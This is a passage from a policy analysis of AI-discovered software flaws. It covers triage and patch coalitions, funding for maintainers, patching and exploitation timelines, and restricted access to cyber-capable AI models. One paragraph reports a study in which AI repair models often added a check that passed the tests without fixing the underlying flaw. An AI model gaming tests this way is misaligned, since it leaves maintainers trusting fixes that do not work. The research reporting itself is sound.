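Several companies are trying to do more of the work before a maintainer hears about a flaw. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. That is about 16 per project, which a small team might manage over a few months. This spares maintainers most of the reading, but somebody still has to fix the reported flaws.

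Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by Chainguard, removes duplicates, sends reports in batches and writes patches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and produced more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). It also plans to rebuild affected software with the fix before a flaw becomes public, which could protect some users before the project's own maintainers release anything. But Athena's patches reach everyone who uses the original code only if the project accepts them.

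The Linux Foundation's Akrites is building a standard disclosure procedure and a shared response team that projects without security staff can call. The US government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse is attempting something similar. With so many coalitions working at once, the same volunteers could easily receive reports of one flaw from several of them, unless the coalitions compare their lists first.

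OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which Moon covered at its launch on June 23, puts more emphasis on repair, and the company's November run on Linux produced a patch with each confirmed flaw. The main doubt is whether such patches are correct. Mierczuk and colleagues expected the AI to fail or add a new flaw more than 30 percent of the time, and the results of their test were worse. The models often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was currently more likely to do harm than to fix the flaw. The flaws they tested were harder than most, but a maintainer who receives a patch doesn't know in advance whether it is for a hard flaw.

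### What money can speed up

Anthropic pays six security firms for review, and a government could buy the same service for any project that receives a flood of AI reports, whoever sent them. The best sign that checking leads to fixes comes from a very small program run by Cornelißen, which uses AI to search for flaws, then checks each finding and attaches a demonstration before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 reports it has sent to 15 projects, compared with 12 percent of Anthropic's.

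Cornelißen averaged eight reports per project and Anthropic seven and a half, so volume from a single sender doesn't explain the difference. It might arise because Anthropic scans famous projects that others are scanning too, because its reports may be more recent, or because Cornelißen is describing his own service. Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's reports also went to maintainers without an outside check. Anthropic could show how much the checking helps by publishing separate patch rates for its checked and unchecked reports, without naming any projects.

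Paying maintainers addresses the slower step, which is fixing reported vulnerabilities. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which companies and foundations support, is one model. Each project in the spring 2026 round would get $10,000, three weeks of security training, AI tools and cloud credits, according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*. Fifty projects took part, and GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* credits the combination of money, training and tools with improving their security. Because the projects got everything at once, the effect of the money can't be separated from that of the training and tools. If an experienced engineer costs $150,000 a year, $10,000 pays for less than four weeks of work.

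Clearing the whole backlog would not be very expensive. In November, about 4,460 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported had no known patch. If an engineer needed three days to confirm, repair, test and release each fix, the work would take about 61 years of one engineer's time and cost $9 million at the same salary. At ten days each, it would cost about $30 million, roughly what DARPA paid in prizes for the AI Cyber Challenge. Some of these reports are wrong or not worth fixing, which would lower the cost, but new reports keep arriving.

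Money may be easier to find than qualified engineers. An engineer new to a project needs weeks, and the existing maintainers' help, to learn its code. The maintainers also have to trust newcomers enough to let them change software that millions of people run. Funding therefore probably works best when it lets people who already know the code spend more time on it, and worst when it arrives after they have quit. Mbed TLS, for example, will be hard to rescue in May 2027 no matter how much money is offered.

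Maintainers would spend less time on each flaw if reports came with a demonstration and a tested patch, because they could review a fix instead of writing one. OpenSSF advises developers never to trust AI patches blindly and to add an automatic test for every repaired flaw, so that it can't return unnoticed. Many small projects have few such tests. A grant that pays for them makes every later patch safer to accept, including those written by AI, and gives attackers little help.

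Companies' free help does not always reach the projects that need it most. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes a service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This condition is sensible, since unreviewed findings would add to the backlog of a team that is already behind. But it excludes projects like the invented file-opening library, whose two volunteers took three weeks to triage a single report.

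The evidence that money speeds up repair still comes mostly from comparing organizations that have staff with projects that don't, and the two groups differ in many other ways. A public funder could get better evidence at little cost. If more projects qualify for grants than the budget allows, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how long the winners and the others take to fix reported flaws.

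## How long fixes take to reach running systems

A released patch protects a system only after somebody installs it. The hospital in the invented example needed 184 days. Published figures for real organizations range from nine days to more than a year, partly because organizations differ and partly because researchers count different things.

### Nine days or 43

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, summarized in its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), covers more than 22,000 cases. Attackers most often got in by exploiting a flaw, which was the first step in 31 percent of breaches, compared with 13 percent for stolen passwords. Organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the KEV flaws on their systems, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median time to fix a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43.

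The median organization also had 50 percent more KEV flaws to fix than the year before. If the hospital had 100 such flaws in the first year and fully fixed 38, it would have 150 in the second year and fully fix 39. By this rough calculation, organizations fully fixed about as many flaws as before and fell behind because they had more to fix.

Qualys, which sells software for finding and patching flaws, supplied some of Verizon's data. Its own report, *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026), gives a median of only nine days from detecting a KEV flaw to closing it, the same as the year before.

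Both medians can be correct. Qualys measures how long it takes to fix one flaw on one machine, while Verizon measures how long an organization takes to fix the flaw everywhere. Suppose a flaw affects 100 of the hospital's computers. Half of them have the patch by day nine, most of the others get it over the next three weeks, and the last old server gets it on day 43. Qualys's method would give a median of nine days for this flaw, and Verizon's would record 43 days for the hospital.

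Both figures also leave out unfinished repairs. If the hospital never patches the old server, Qualys' median hardly changes, and Verizon counts the flaw among the 74 percent not fully fixed. The 43 days therefore presumably describe only the minority of flaws that organizations finished fixing.

The credit-rating company Moody's puts the median time to patch known exploited flaws at 87 days, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). A different group of organizations or an earlier starting point could easily explain the difference. A government that wants to know whether its program speeds up patching would therefore have to define its measure before the program starts and keep that definition throughout.

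### The repairs that nobody finishes

Qualys also followed every instance, fixed or not, from the day CISA listed the flaw. The data cover about a billion instances at more than 10,000 organizations over four years, each running from November to October. The table gives the percentage of instances still open.

| Days after KEV listing | 2021–22 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
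| 0 | 76 | 92 | 80 | 86 |
| 7 | 62 | 71 | 60 | 68 |
| 28 | 45 | 35 | 27 | 35 |
| 91 | 32 | 19 | 15 | 21 |
| 364 | 18 | 7 | 5 | 9 |

The first row is below 100 because some owners patch before CISA lists the flaw. Patching got faster at every point from the second year to the third, then slowed in the fourth to about its second-year speed. Meanwhile, the number of instances grew from 69 million to 527 million. Some of that growth came from Qualys monitoring more organizations, but the company says most came from more flaws per organization.

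Abbasi (2026), Qualys' head of threat research, argues in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* that no incremental spending on staff, tools or procedures can close the gap, and that only automation can. That would be bad news for public funding. In a passage quoted by runZero (2026), another security company, Verizon's full report similarly suggests that the data may be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for patching. Even at their best, organizations fix only 30 to 40 percent of KEV instances in the first week after detecting them.

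The share of vulnerability instances that owners close within a week of detection has stayed about the same while the number detected has grown almost eightfold. According to Qualys, owners closed about 26 million instances within a week in the first year and about 210 million in the fourth. A shortage of workers would have pushed the share down sharply. The steady share suggests that owners are instead waiting for tests to finish or for a night when the system can restart, which takes about as long for ten thousand machines as for ten. If so, paying people to install more patches would help little, but paying for faster testing could help a lot.

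The setback in the fourth year may also be smaller than it looks. The share still open after a week rose by eight percentage points, but five of those points were already present on day 0. Fewer owners had patched before the listing, perhaps because CISA now lists flaws sooner. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) found that the median time from a serious flaw's publication to its KEV listing fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. Qualys measures from the listing, so an earlier listing makes owners look slower even if they patch at the same speed. Measured from detection, the share still open after a week rose only from 58 percent to 60 percent.

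After 364 days, about 9 percent of the instances, or 47 million, were still open. The curve was almost flat by then, and Qualys concludes that normal procedures will never fix them. That is probably too strong, because by Qualys' last count, owners had closed 4.4 million of the 15.1 million instances in the previous year's group that were still open after 364 days.

The 9 percent may also be too high. Qualys had watched the most recently listed flaws for less than a year, and it seems to have counted unfixed instances as open at day 364 even when it had watched them for only a few months, because the newest group's total open at day 364 is almost identical to its total open at the last count. Qualys expects the opposite error, that the short observation period makes the end of the curve look slightly better than it is.

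### When the attacks begin

Estimates of time-to-exploit vary even more than estimates of patching time. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a mean of about minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began on average about a week before the patch came out. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of an attack. *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old* (Heaton, 2026), which covers nearly the whole KEV catalog, gives 242 days.

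| Source | Flaws included | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Those attacked in 2025 | Mean, patch to first attack | −7 days |
| Rapid7 | Serious ones, newly published in 2025 | Median, publication to KEV listing | 5 days |
| Garrity | 495 first seen in attacks in early 2026 | Median, publication to first evidence | 80 days |
| Heaton | 1,732 in the KEV catalog | Median, publication to KEV listing | 242 days |

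Defenders can have a head start on some flaws even when the average is negative. Suppose attackers use five flaws 30 days before the patch and five others 16 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, yet owners had more than two weeks to act on half the flaws. Garrity's data are consistent with this. About 23 percent of the flaws in his sample had evidence of an attack on or before the day of publication, so owners had at least some warning for the other 77 percent.

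Counting only recent flaws also makes attackers look faster. If attackers began exploiting each flaw at a random time in the two years after publication, the true median would be one year. But a researcher who looked on December 31 at the flaws published that year would see only the early exploitation, and would report a median of about three and a half months. This effect probably explains part of Rapid7's five-day figure. It may also explain part of a later finding by the same company, reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026).

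Heaton's method errs in the opposite direction. When CISA started the catalog in 2021, it added many flaws that were already years old, and it may list a flaw long after the first attack. By his count, 45 percent of the flaws had been public for more than a year before CISA listed them. Heaton, who runs a small consultancy, used the figure to argue that companies focus too much on newly reported flaws and too little on old ones. That advice holds even if 242 days is an overestimate.

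All four figures share a larger bias, because they include only flaws that somebody attacked. Of the 48,172 flaws published in 2025, Qualys counts 357, or 0.74 percent, that were remotely exploitable, had working exploit code and were being exploited. A typical flaw is never exploited, so its time-to-exploit is infinite. An owner who treats "minus seven days" as the deadline for every patch would spend most of the effort on flaws that attackers never use.

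Qualys studied 52 heavily attacked flaws and reports that for 88 percent of them, the average organization patched after attacks had begun. For 29 of the 52, the first known attack came on or before the day of disclosure, so no owner could have patched in time. Owners were also too slow on about 17 of the other 23. For one of these flaws, the first known attack came 71 days after disclosure, but owners took 242 days on average to patch. These figures use the first known attack anywhere in the world, and most owners are not the first victim. Qualys also acknowledges that the 52 flaws probably lean toward famous cases.

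### How much of the speed comes from AI

Most of the fall in time-to-exploit happened before AI could do much of this work. The average dropped by 58 days between 2018 and 2023, the decline that Healey and Jain discussed. It then fell by only 12 more, reaching minus one day in 2024 and minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). The number of zero-days in use didn't surge either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), at Google, count 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

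Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) says that 2025 was not the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most intrusions to ordinary human and organizational failures. The breaches in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) all took place before November 2025, so it can't measure the effect of models released since then. It finds that attackers had begun to use AI in many parts of their work, mostly for things they already knew how to do. Less than 2.5 percent of the AI-assisted malware it examined used a rare technique.

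The figures for 2026 are mixed on whether attacks are speeding up. Garrity's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, which suggests that they are. But the share of flaws attacked on or before publication also fell, from about 29 percent to 23 percent, back to its 2024 level, according to *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026). Attackers began exploiting about 200 newly published flaws within a month of publication, nearly the same as in earlier half-years, although the number of published flaws had risen 45 percent in six months. If AI had removed attackers' main limit, the number of flaws exploited within a month should have grown.

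Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports Rapid7's third-quarter finding that attackers took three days on average to exploit serious flaws. AI appeared in just 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, but that figure is probably too low, since an exploit seldom carries any sign of what wrote it. Google has identified one attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the flaw first.

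So AI explains little of the record up to 2025, and an unknown but probably growing share of what has happened since.

### What faster attackers or faster owners would change

By the time CISA lists a flaw, someone has already exploited it, and 86 percent of the instances in Qualys' latest group were still unfixed on the day of listing. For most owners, the risk depends on how much later attackers reach them. The table is based on the 2024–25 curve, and values between the published points are estimates.

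| Attackers arrive, days after listing | Still open | If attackers take half as long | If owners patch twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 76% | 55% |
| 28 | 35% | 55% | 28% |
| 91 | 21% | 30% | 13% |

If attackers and system owners both become twice as fast, the share of machines still unpatched when attackers arrive stays the same. When attackers arrive at 28 days, doubling only their speed exposes many more machines than doubling only the owners' speed protects. This is because most patching happens in the first few weeks, so an attacker who arrives on day 14 instead of day 28 finds many more unpatched machines. When attackers arrive later than 28 days, the two effects are about equal.

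About 78 percent of instances on this curve were still open on day three, CISA's limit for fixing the most dangerous flaws.

The share of instances open when attackers arrive is only part of the danger, because attacks continue. If attacks start on the listing day and last a year, the average instance is open to them for about 68 days. The 9 percent that stay open all year account for about 33 of those days. If owners patched everything else twice as fast and left these untouched, the average would fall to about 51 days. If owners patched the 9 percent as fast as they now patch the rest, it would fall to about 39. The gain from patching the 9 percent faster would be smaller if Qualys' figure is too high, or if many of these machines sit where attackers can't reach them. Still, a public program that finds and fixes neglected machines could do more good than one that helps careful organizations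 patch faster.

Searching for flaws is also easier to justify if fixes take an average of 68 days to reach systems, rather than the 144 days in Lohn and Jackson's patch-race model. For a flaw that attackers could use in secret for a year, the chance of rediscovery needed to justify searching falls from 28 percent to about 16 percent, which is close to the rates at which two honest researchers found the same flaw in the 2017 studies. But owners probably patch KEV flaws faster than others, so the threshold for an ordinary flaw is higher.

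Late patching also doesn't explain most breaches, since 69 percent begin in some other way, according to runZero. In Rapid7's own investigations in 2025, the most common way in was a valid account with weak or missing multi-factor authentication, at 43.9 percent. Even perfect patching would not stop those attacks, and some of the attackers it did stop would switch to stolen passwords.

### Machines that update themselves

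In Qualys' data, patching time depends most on the type of machine. For laptops, phones and desktop programs, the median time to close a flaw was consistently under 14 days, even when a single flaw had more than 12 million instances. For network equipment and the server software behind company systems, medians of 116 to 232 days were common.

The laptops are faster mostly because their updates install without anyone having to decide on them. In a well-run automatic update, the maker sends the new version to a small share of machines first, watches for crashes, and then sends it to everyone else. If something breaks, the maker withdraws it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did so much damage partly because it went to customers all at once. Staged automatic updates need many similar machines, so that a failure on a few gives useful warning about the rest, and those machines must be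 able to restart overnight without harm.

Servers rarely meet those conditions. A company's record system may have a dozen other programs attached to it, in a combination that exists nowhere else, so its staff learn little from a trial on another company's machines. Tenable, another supplier of Verizon's data, found in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that more than half of the affected machines were unpatched in nearly every product category. The worst categories were developer tools, software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, and remote management software. An intruder who takes over either of the last two can often control many other systems.

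Before disclosure, attackers had already used most of the flaws in the group affecting firewalls and similar devices at the edge of a network, so faster patching couldn't have protected the first victims. Qualys recommends keeping an accurate list of these devices and having ways to block attacks until a patch arrives.

Hospitals are among the slowest to patch. Officials at the health research agency ARPA-H have cited an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, a delay that the agency's own hospital patching program aims to shorten. But a few very late patches can raise the average far above the typical time. For one flaw in Qualys' data, in a widely used kit for building business software, the median was 49 days and the average 266, because a few machines went unpatched for a very long time. If hospitals followed the same pattern, their median would be about 90 days, which is still slow. A hospital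 that patches most of its machines in three months and forgets some for years needs different help from one that takes 16 months to patch everything.

Some of the delay is reasonable. A nurse may need an infusion pump at any hour, and a faulty update could harm a patient sooner than an attacker would. Device makers often have to test a change before the hospital may install it. Factories and power plants face similar limits. Their control equipment may have to run for months until the next planned shutdown, and it often stays in use for decades.

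Verizon's breakdown by industry suggests that faster patching would prevent only some breaches. Attackers got in through exploited flaws in 20 percent of health-care breaches and 38 percent of manufacturing breaches. Staff mistakes, such as sending records to the wrong person, had long caused a high share of health-care breaches, and Verizon still finds them a chronic problem there. For a hospital with little money, training and better login checks may prevent as many breaches as faster patching.

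Automatic updates already work for ordinary computers, and a government can spread them cheaply by requiring them in whatever it buys. Servers and medical devices need a different kind of public help. Somebody has to pay for a realistic copy of the system where staff can test each patch, or replace the equipment that can't be patched. A small clinic could also rent software that the vendor runs on its own servers. The vendor then installs one patch for all its customers, but an intruder who breaks into the vendor may reach all of them too.

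### When the warning helps attackers first

Public information about a flaw has always helped both attackers and defenders, and attackers now act on it within hours. CrowdStrike found that attackers exploited 91 percent of flaws within 48 hours when there was public proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how a flaw can be exploited. Lagonsin (2026), in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*, reports that the fastest took 35 minutes. But attackers use well under 1 percent of all published flaws, so the 91 percent probably covers only the flaws that attackers went on to use, not every flaw with public code.

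Patches also give away information, but turning one into an exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google found an AI framework built to do this. One discovery can't show how many attackers have such tools, but it makes the faster-attacker column in the last table more realistic. It also fits Google's view that most of this year's growth in exploited flaws comes from n-days.

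The period before a patch is also becoming less safe. Coordinated disclosure relies on an embargo, which keeps a flaw secret until the fix is ready. Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer who works on the OCaml programming language, found that his AI agents could locate a flaw well before the public patch, when he had only a rough idea of what it was about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes his conclusion that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough for attackers. The programmer Simon Willison added that such fast discovery appears incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes.

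This is one maintainer's experience with code he knows well, and a stranger chasing every rumor would run many searches that found nothing. But searches are inexpensive to run, and even a weak hint narrows them. The finding is also relevant to Project Zero's trial of naming affected products early, which Willis didn't expect to help attackers much. A product's name is a weaker hint than Madhavapeddy had, but Willis's judgment needs another look now that a hint can start an automatic search.

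According to one commenter on Schneier's post, Madhavapeddy proposes developing fixes in private, releasing new versions continuously, and blocking attacks on the network before users have the patch. Continuous releases would hide security fixes among ordinary changes, though an AI tool may be able to pick them out. They would also make more work for owners who have to test each version. This is no burden for a phone that updates itself, but it could worsen a hospital's backlog.

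An owner who can't patch in time can still switch the system off. The flaws behind the website shutdowns in the week of October 19, 2026, were in PHP. Quintin notes that Facebook, WordPress, Wikipedia and Etsy use PHP or began with it. Attackers were already concentrating on this kind of software. Garrity found that a third of the flaws first exploited in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the programs used to build and edit websites, and many of these flaws were in add-ons for WordPress.

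PHP runs on the server, so the owner of a small site usually depends on a hosting company to update it. A host can patch thousands of sites in one night, which makes it a good example of the shared defenses Healey favors. Someone who runs a single old server has to update PHP alone, and the site's code may not run on the new version.

A hospital can't switch off its patient records while it waits for a patch, a test and a free night to install it. A shop could close its website for two days and lose only those days' sales. The hospital needs a way to block the attack in the meantime, such as a filter in front of the record system that rejects the kind of request the attack depends on. Security staff call this virtual patching. It requires no restart, and one team could write the filter for every hospital that uses the same software. Attackers can sometimes rephrase the request to get past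 the filter, and the hospital still has to install the real patch. But when the wait for that patch lasts months, a filter that works for a few weeks covers the period when most of the machines are still vulnerable.

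## Whether defenders can be kept ahead in access to AI tools

Slow patching would do less harm if defenders could use the best AI models for some months before attackers had anything as good. In that time, defenders could find and fix flaws, and many owners would install the patches. Differential access is meant to create this lead, and AI companies tried it on a large scale in 2026.

### Promoting, managing or denying access

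The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) defines differential access in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) as shaping who can use AI systems with advanced cyber abilities so that defenders gain an advantage. AI companies already withheld some abilities to prevent misuse, but IAPS thought they paid too little attention to which defenders could use those abilities safely.

IAPS asks developers to grade a model's cyber skills from 0 to 6, on a scale based on one from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A score of 2 matches an apprentice's skill, a 4 an expert's, and a 6 that of a well-funded state's hackers. If a model scores 2 on one kind of task and 5 on another, the developer should treat it as a 5. IAPS recommends giving fewer people access to riskier models.

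| Approach | Suits | IAPS's example |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Low-risk abilities | Many startups and vendors get early access and financial incentives to build AI security products for critical infrastructure |
| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Many vetted researchers may use a model that writes exploits to test open-source code, while the developer monitors them |
| Deny by default | Abilities close to a state's | The model's owner, perhaps a government, lets very few people use it but runs test attacks for other organizations |

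Even under "deny by default", IAPS wants some defenders to benefit. If none do, a rival state that builds or steals a similar model will find everyone else unprepared, a danger IAPS calls an "offensive overhang." Managing access avoids some of this danger but requires the developer to vet and monitor many people. When access is narrow, IAPS would favor defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. A vendor that uses a restricted model to scan the hospital record system it sells protects every hospital that installs the resulting patches, including those that could never have qualified for the model.

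### Who got in

Anthropic began close to the restrictive end. On April 7, 2026, it released Mythos Preview only to the members of Project Glasswing. The roughly 50 members were the named launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 40 other organizations.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on June 2. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and health-care organizations. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

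OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program had three levels in mid-2026, and it let in more people at the lower ones. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with ordinary safeguards. Approved defenders got the same model with safeguards that interfered less with work such as analyzing malware or confirming reported flaws. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber to run attacks on systems they were authorized to test. OpenAI reviewed every request, and a company couldn't secure the top level by signing a contract.

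Anthropic soon adopted a similar arrangement. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a guarded model of the Mythos class that anyone could use, and kept the less guarded Mythos 5 for approved users (Poireault, 2026, *New Anthropic Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All*). A week earlier, the company had written that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release and knew of no developer that had them. After June, approved defenders' advantage came mostly from looser safeguards and much less from a better model.

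In October, Anthropic divided approved users into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and exploit writing | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks |
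| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

Nobody needs approval to search their own code for flaws or to patch known problems. The higher tiers require background checks and company-controlled devices. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page states that Anthropic may refuse an organization if its identity can't be confirmed, if a government might force it to hand over its access, or if it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

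The US government helps Anthropic review every application for the top tier and has also intervened more directly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both models returned on July 1. The order suspended all access, so approved defenders, as well as the public, lost Mythos 5 for 19 days. OpenAI also limited the first release of a later model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

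A June executive order asked developers to let the government see their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare analysis concludes that the result works like one. The delay helps defenders only if they can use the model before release. If only government testers have access, the delay postpones the public release without getting more flaws fixed.

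### How far ahead the restricted models were

AISI has tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023. One of its measures is how long human experts need for the tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If models could handle one-hour tasks now, in a year they could handle tasks of nearly three hours at the slower rate, or nearly six at the faster rate. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, did considerably better than even the faster trend.

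The restricted model, Mythos Preview, may not have been ahead of the public GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of AISI's hardest short tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 percent. Two slightly older public models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, passed 52.4 and 48.6 percent. On this test, access to Mythos Preview gave Glasswing's partners no lead over anyone who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

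*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review that Chauvin wrote with Epoch AI, found a larger gap. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The uncertainty is wide, with a 90 percent range of three to 13 months for Mythos Preview.

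The review also explains why others had seen no gap. Some had tested an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. In one of AISI's simulated attacks on a whole network, the version that Glasswing's partners received succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model had succeeded.

The evidence is much weaker for finding flaws, because no available test was hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations published and found 142 percent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent more in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws because they searched much more. The same doubt applies to the 271 Firefox flaws that Schneier called an extraordinary number.

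Several researchers have reported similar results with weaker models. The startup AISLE says that even small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) describes a flaw he accidentally put into the OpenBSD operating system in 1998, which Mythos found 27 years later. By May he had reproduced the discovery with two public Claude models and GLM 5.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. He concludes that defenders should assume attackers are as capable as they are.

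These results weaken Anthropic's claim less than they seem to, because Provos knew exactly where his flaw was. Confirming a flaw in code already singled out is easier than finding one among millions of lines. He also reports that GLM 5.1 searched a widely used library without any steering, which is closer to what an attacker would do, but he gives no count of what it found.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, dismissed the reaction to Mythos as "drama" because smaller or cheaper models could do similar things. Critics had called the podcast host Rob Wiblin's video about Mythos alarmist, and he explains in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was evenly split on whether people had overstated its abilities. LeCun's claim looks more accurate for finding flaws than for writing exploits.

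If weaker public models can find most of the flaws that stronger models find, restricting flaw-finding hurts defenders more than attackers. Restricting exploit-writing holds attackers back more, but it also hurts defenders somewhat, because a working exploit helps a maintainer decide which report to handle first.

### How long a lead lasts

A company can monitor a closed model, tighten its safeguards or shut it off, but it can't do this to copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. The lag between the best closed and open-weight models therefore sets a rough limit on any lead defenders can have. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

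| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI estimates that open models lag frontier models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. A month earlier, one of its officials had estimated five to seven months (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 could both always solve, DeepSeek cost 28 cents per task at advertised prices and Opus cost $12.50.

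AISI is less sure of the simulated-network results because it used only a few networks, and none of them had defenders fighting back. It also warns that the lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If open-weight models follow Mythos Preview by the usual four to seven months, they would catch up between August and November 2026. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the older trend, so if they keep to that trend, they would need 11 to 14 months and catch up between March and June 2027. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models as good within six to 12 months, though some of those models will be closed.

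In the invented example, the hospital installed the patch a little over eight months after the researcher found the flaw. If defenders had a lead of four to seven months, attackers would get an equally good model while the hospital was still exposed. With a lead of 11 to 14 months, the hospital would finish patching about three to six months before attackers got that model. Patching has been slower still in the projects that Anthropic scanned, where maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws it reported seven months after Glasswing began.

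Defenders can keep their lead after attackers match one particular model, because they will have moved on to a newer one. If the lag stays at six months, defenders can find each flaw about six months before attackers with open models do. Attackers can probably find any flaw that defenders don't repair within that time.

If attackers stole a restricted model, defenders would lose their lead at once. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, two IAPS researchers, note in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that such a model is an obvious target. Its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner with access. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the best cyber tools, and each one it gives access to is another possible way for an attacker to get them.

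### Who stays outside

Glasswing's roughly 200 members are a tiny share of the organizations that attackers might target. IAPS recognized this problem in 2025. In its sample scheme, the makers of major operating systems get nearly full access, smaller trusted firms get partial access, and everyone else gets an ordinary guarded model. This helps prevent leaks, because a thief could steal a login from a small organization with weak security. But it gives the least help to water utilities, schools and clinics, which IAPS describes as "target-rich, cyber-poor."

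Anthropic's Defense Access tier is much easier to join, but it still requires a paid plan, and from December 15, 2026, members must also use a phishing-resistant login. A small town whose only IT technician is already behind on updates might reasonably decide not to join.

A security firm could use the model on the town's behalf. Anthropic lets approved firms apply to do this, as long as the customer sees only finished work, such as a report or a repaired program. Under OpenAI's mid-2026 rules, approved users could test other people's systems with permission but could not build their access into a product for customers. Most small organizations will probably benefit from the strongest models only through such services.

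People in poorer countries face a wider gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than 10 percent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment, and the US government helps decide who enters the top tier. Both practices may be prudent, but a hospital in a country the US distrusts could be shut out however good its intentions, while attackers in the same country can download GLM-5.2.

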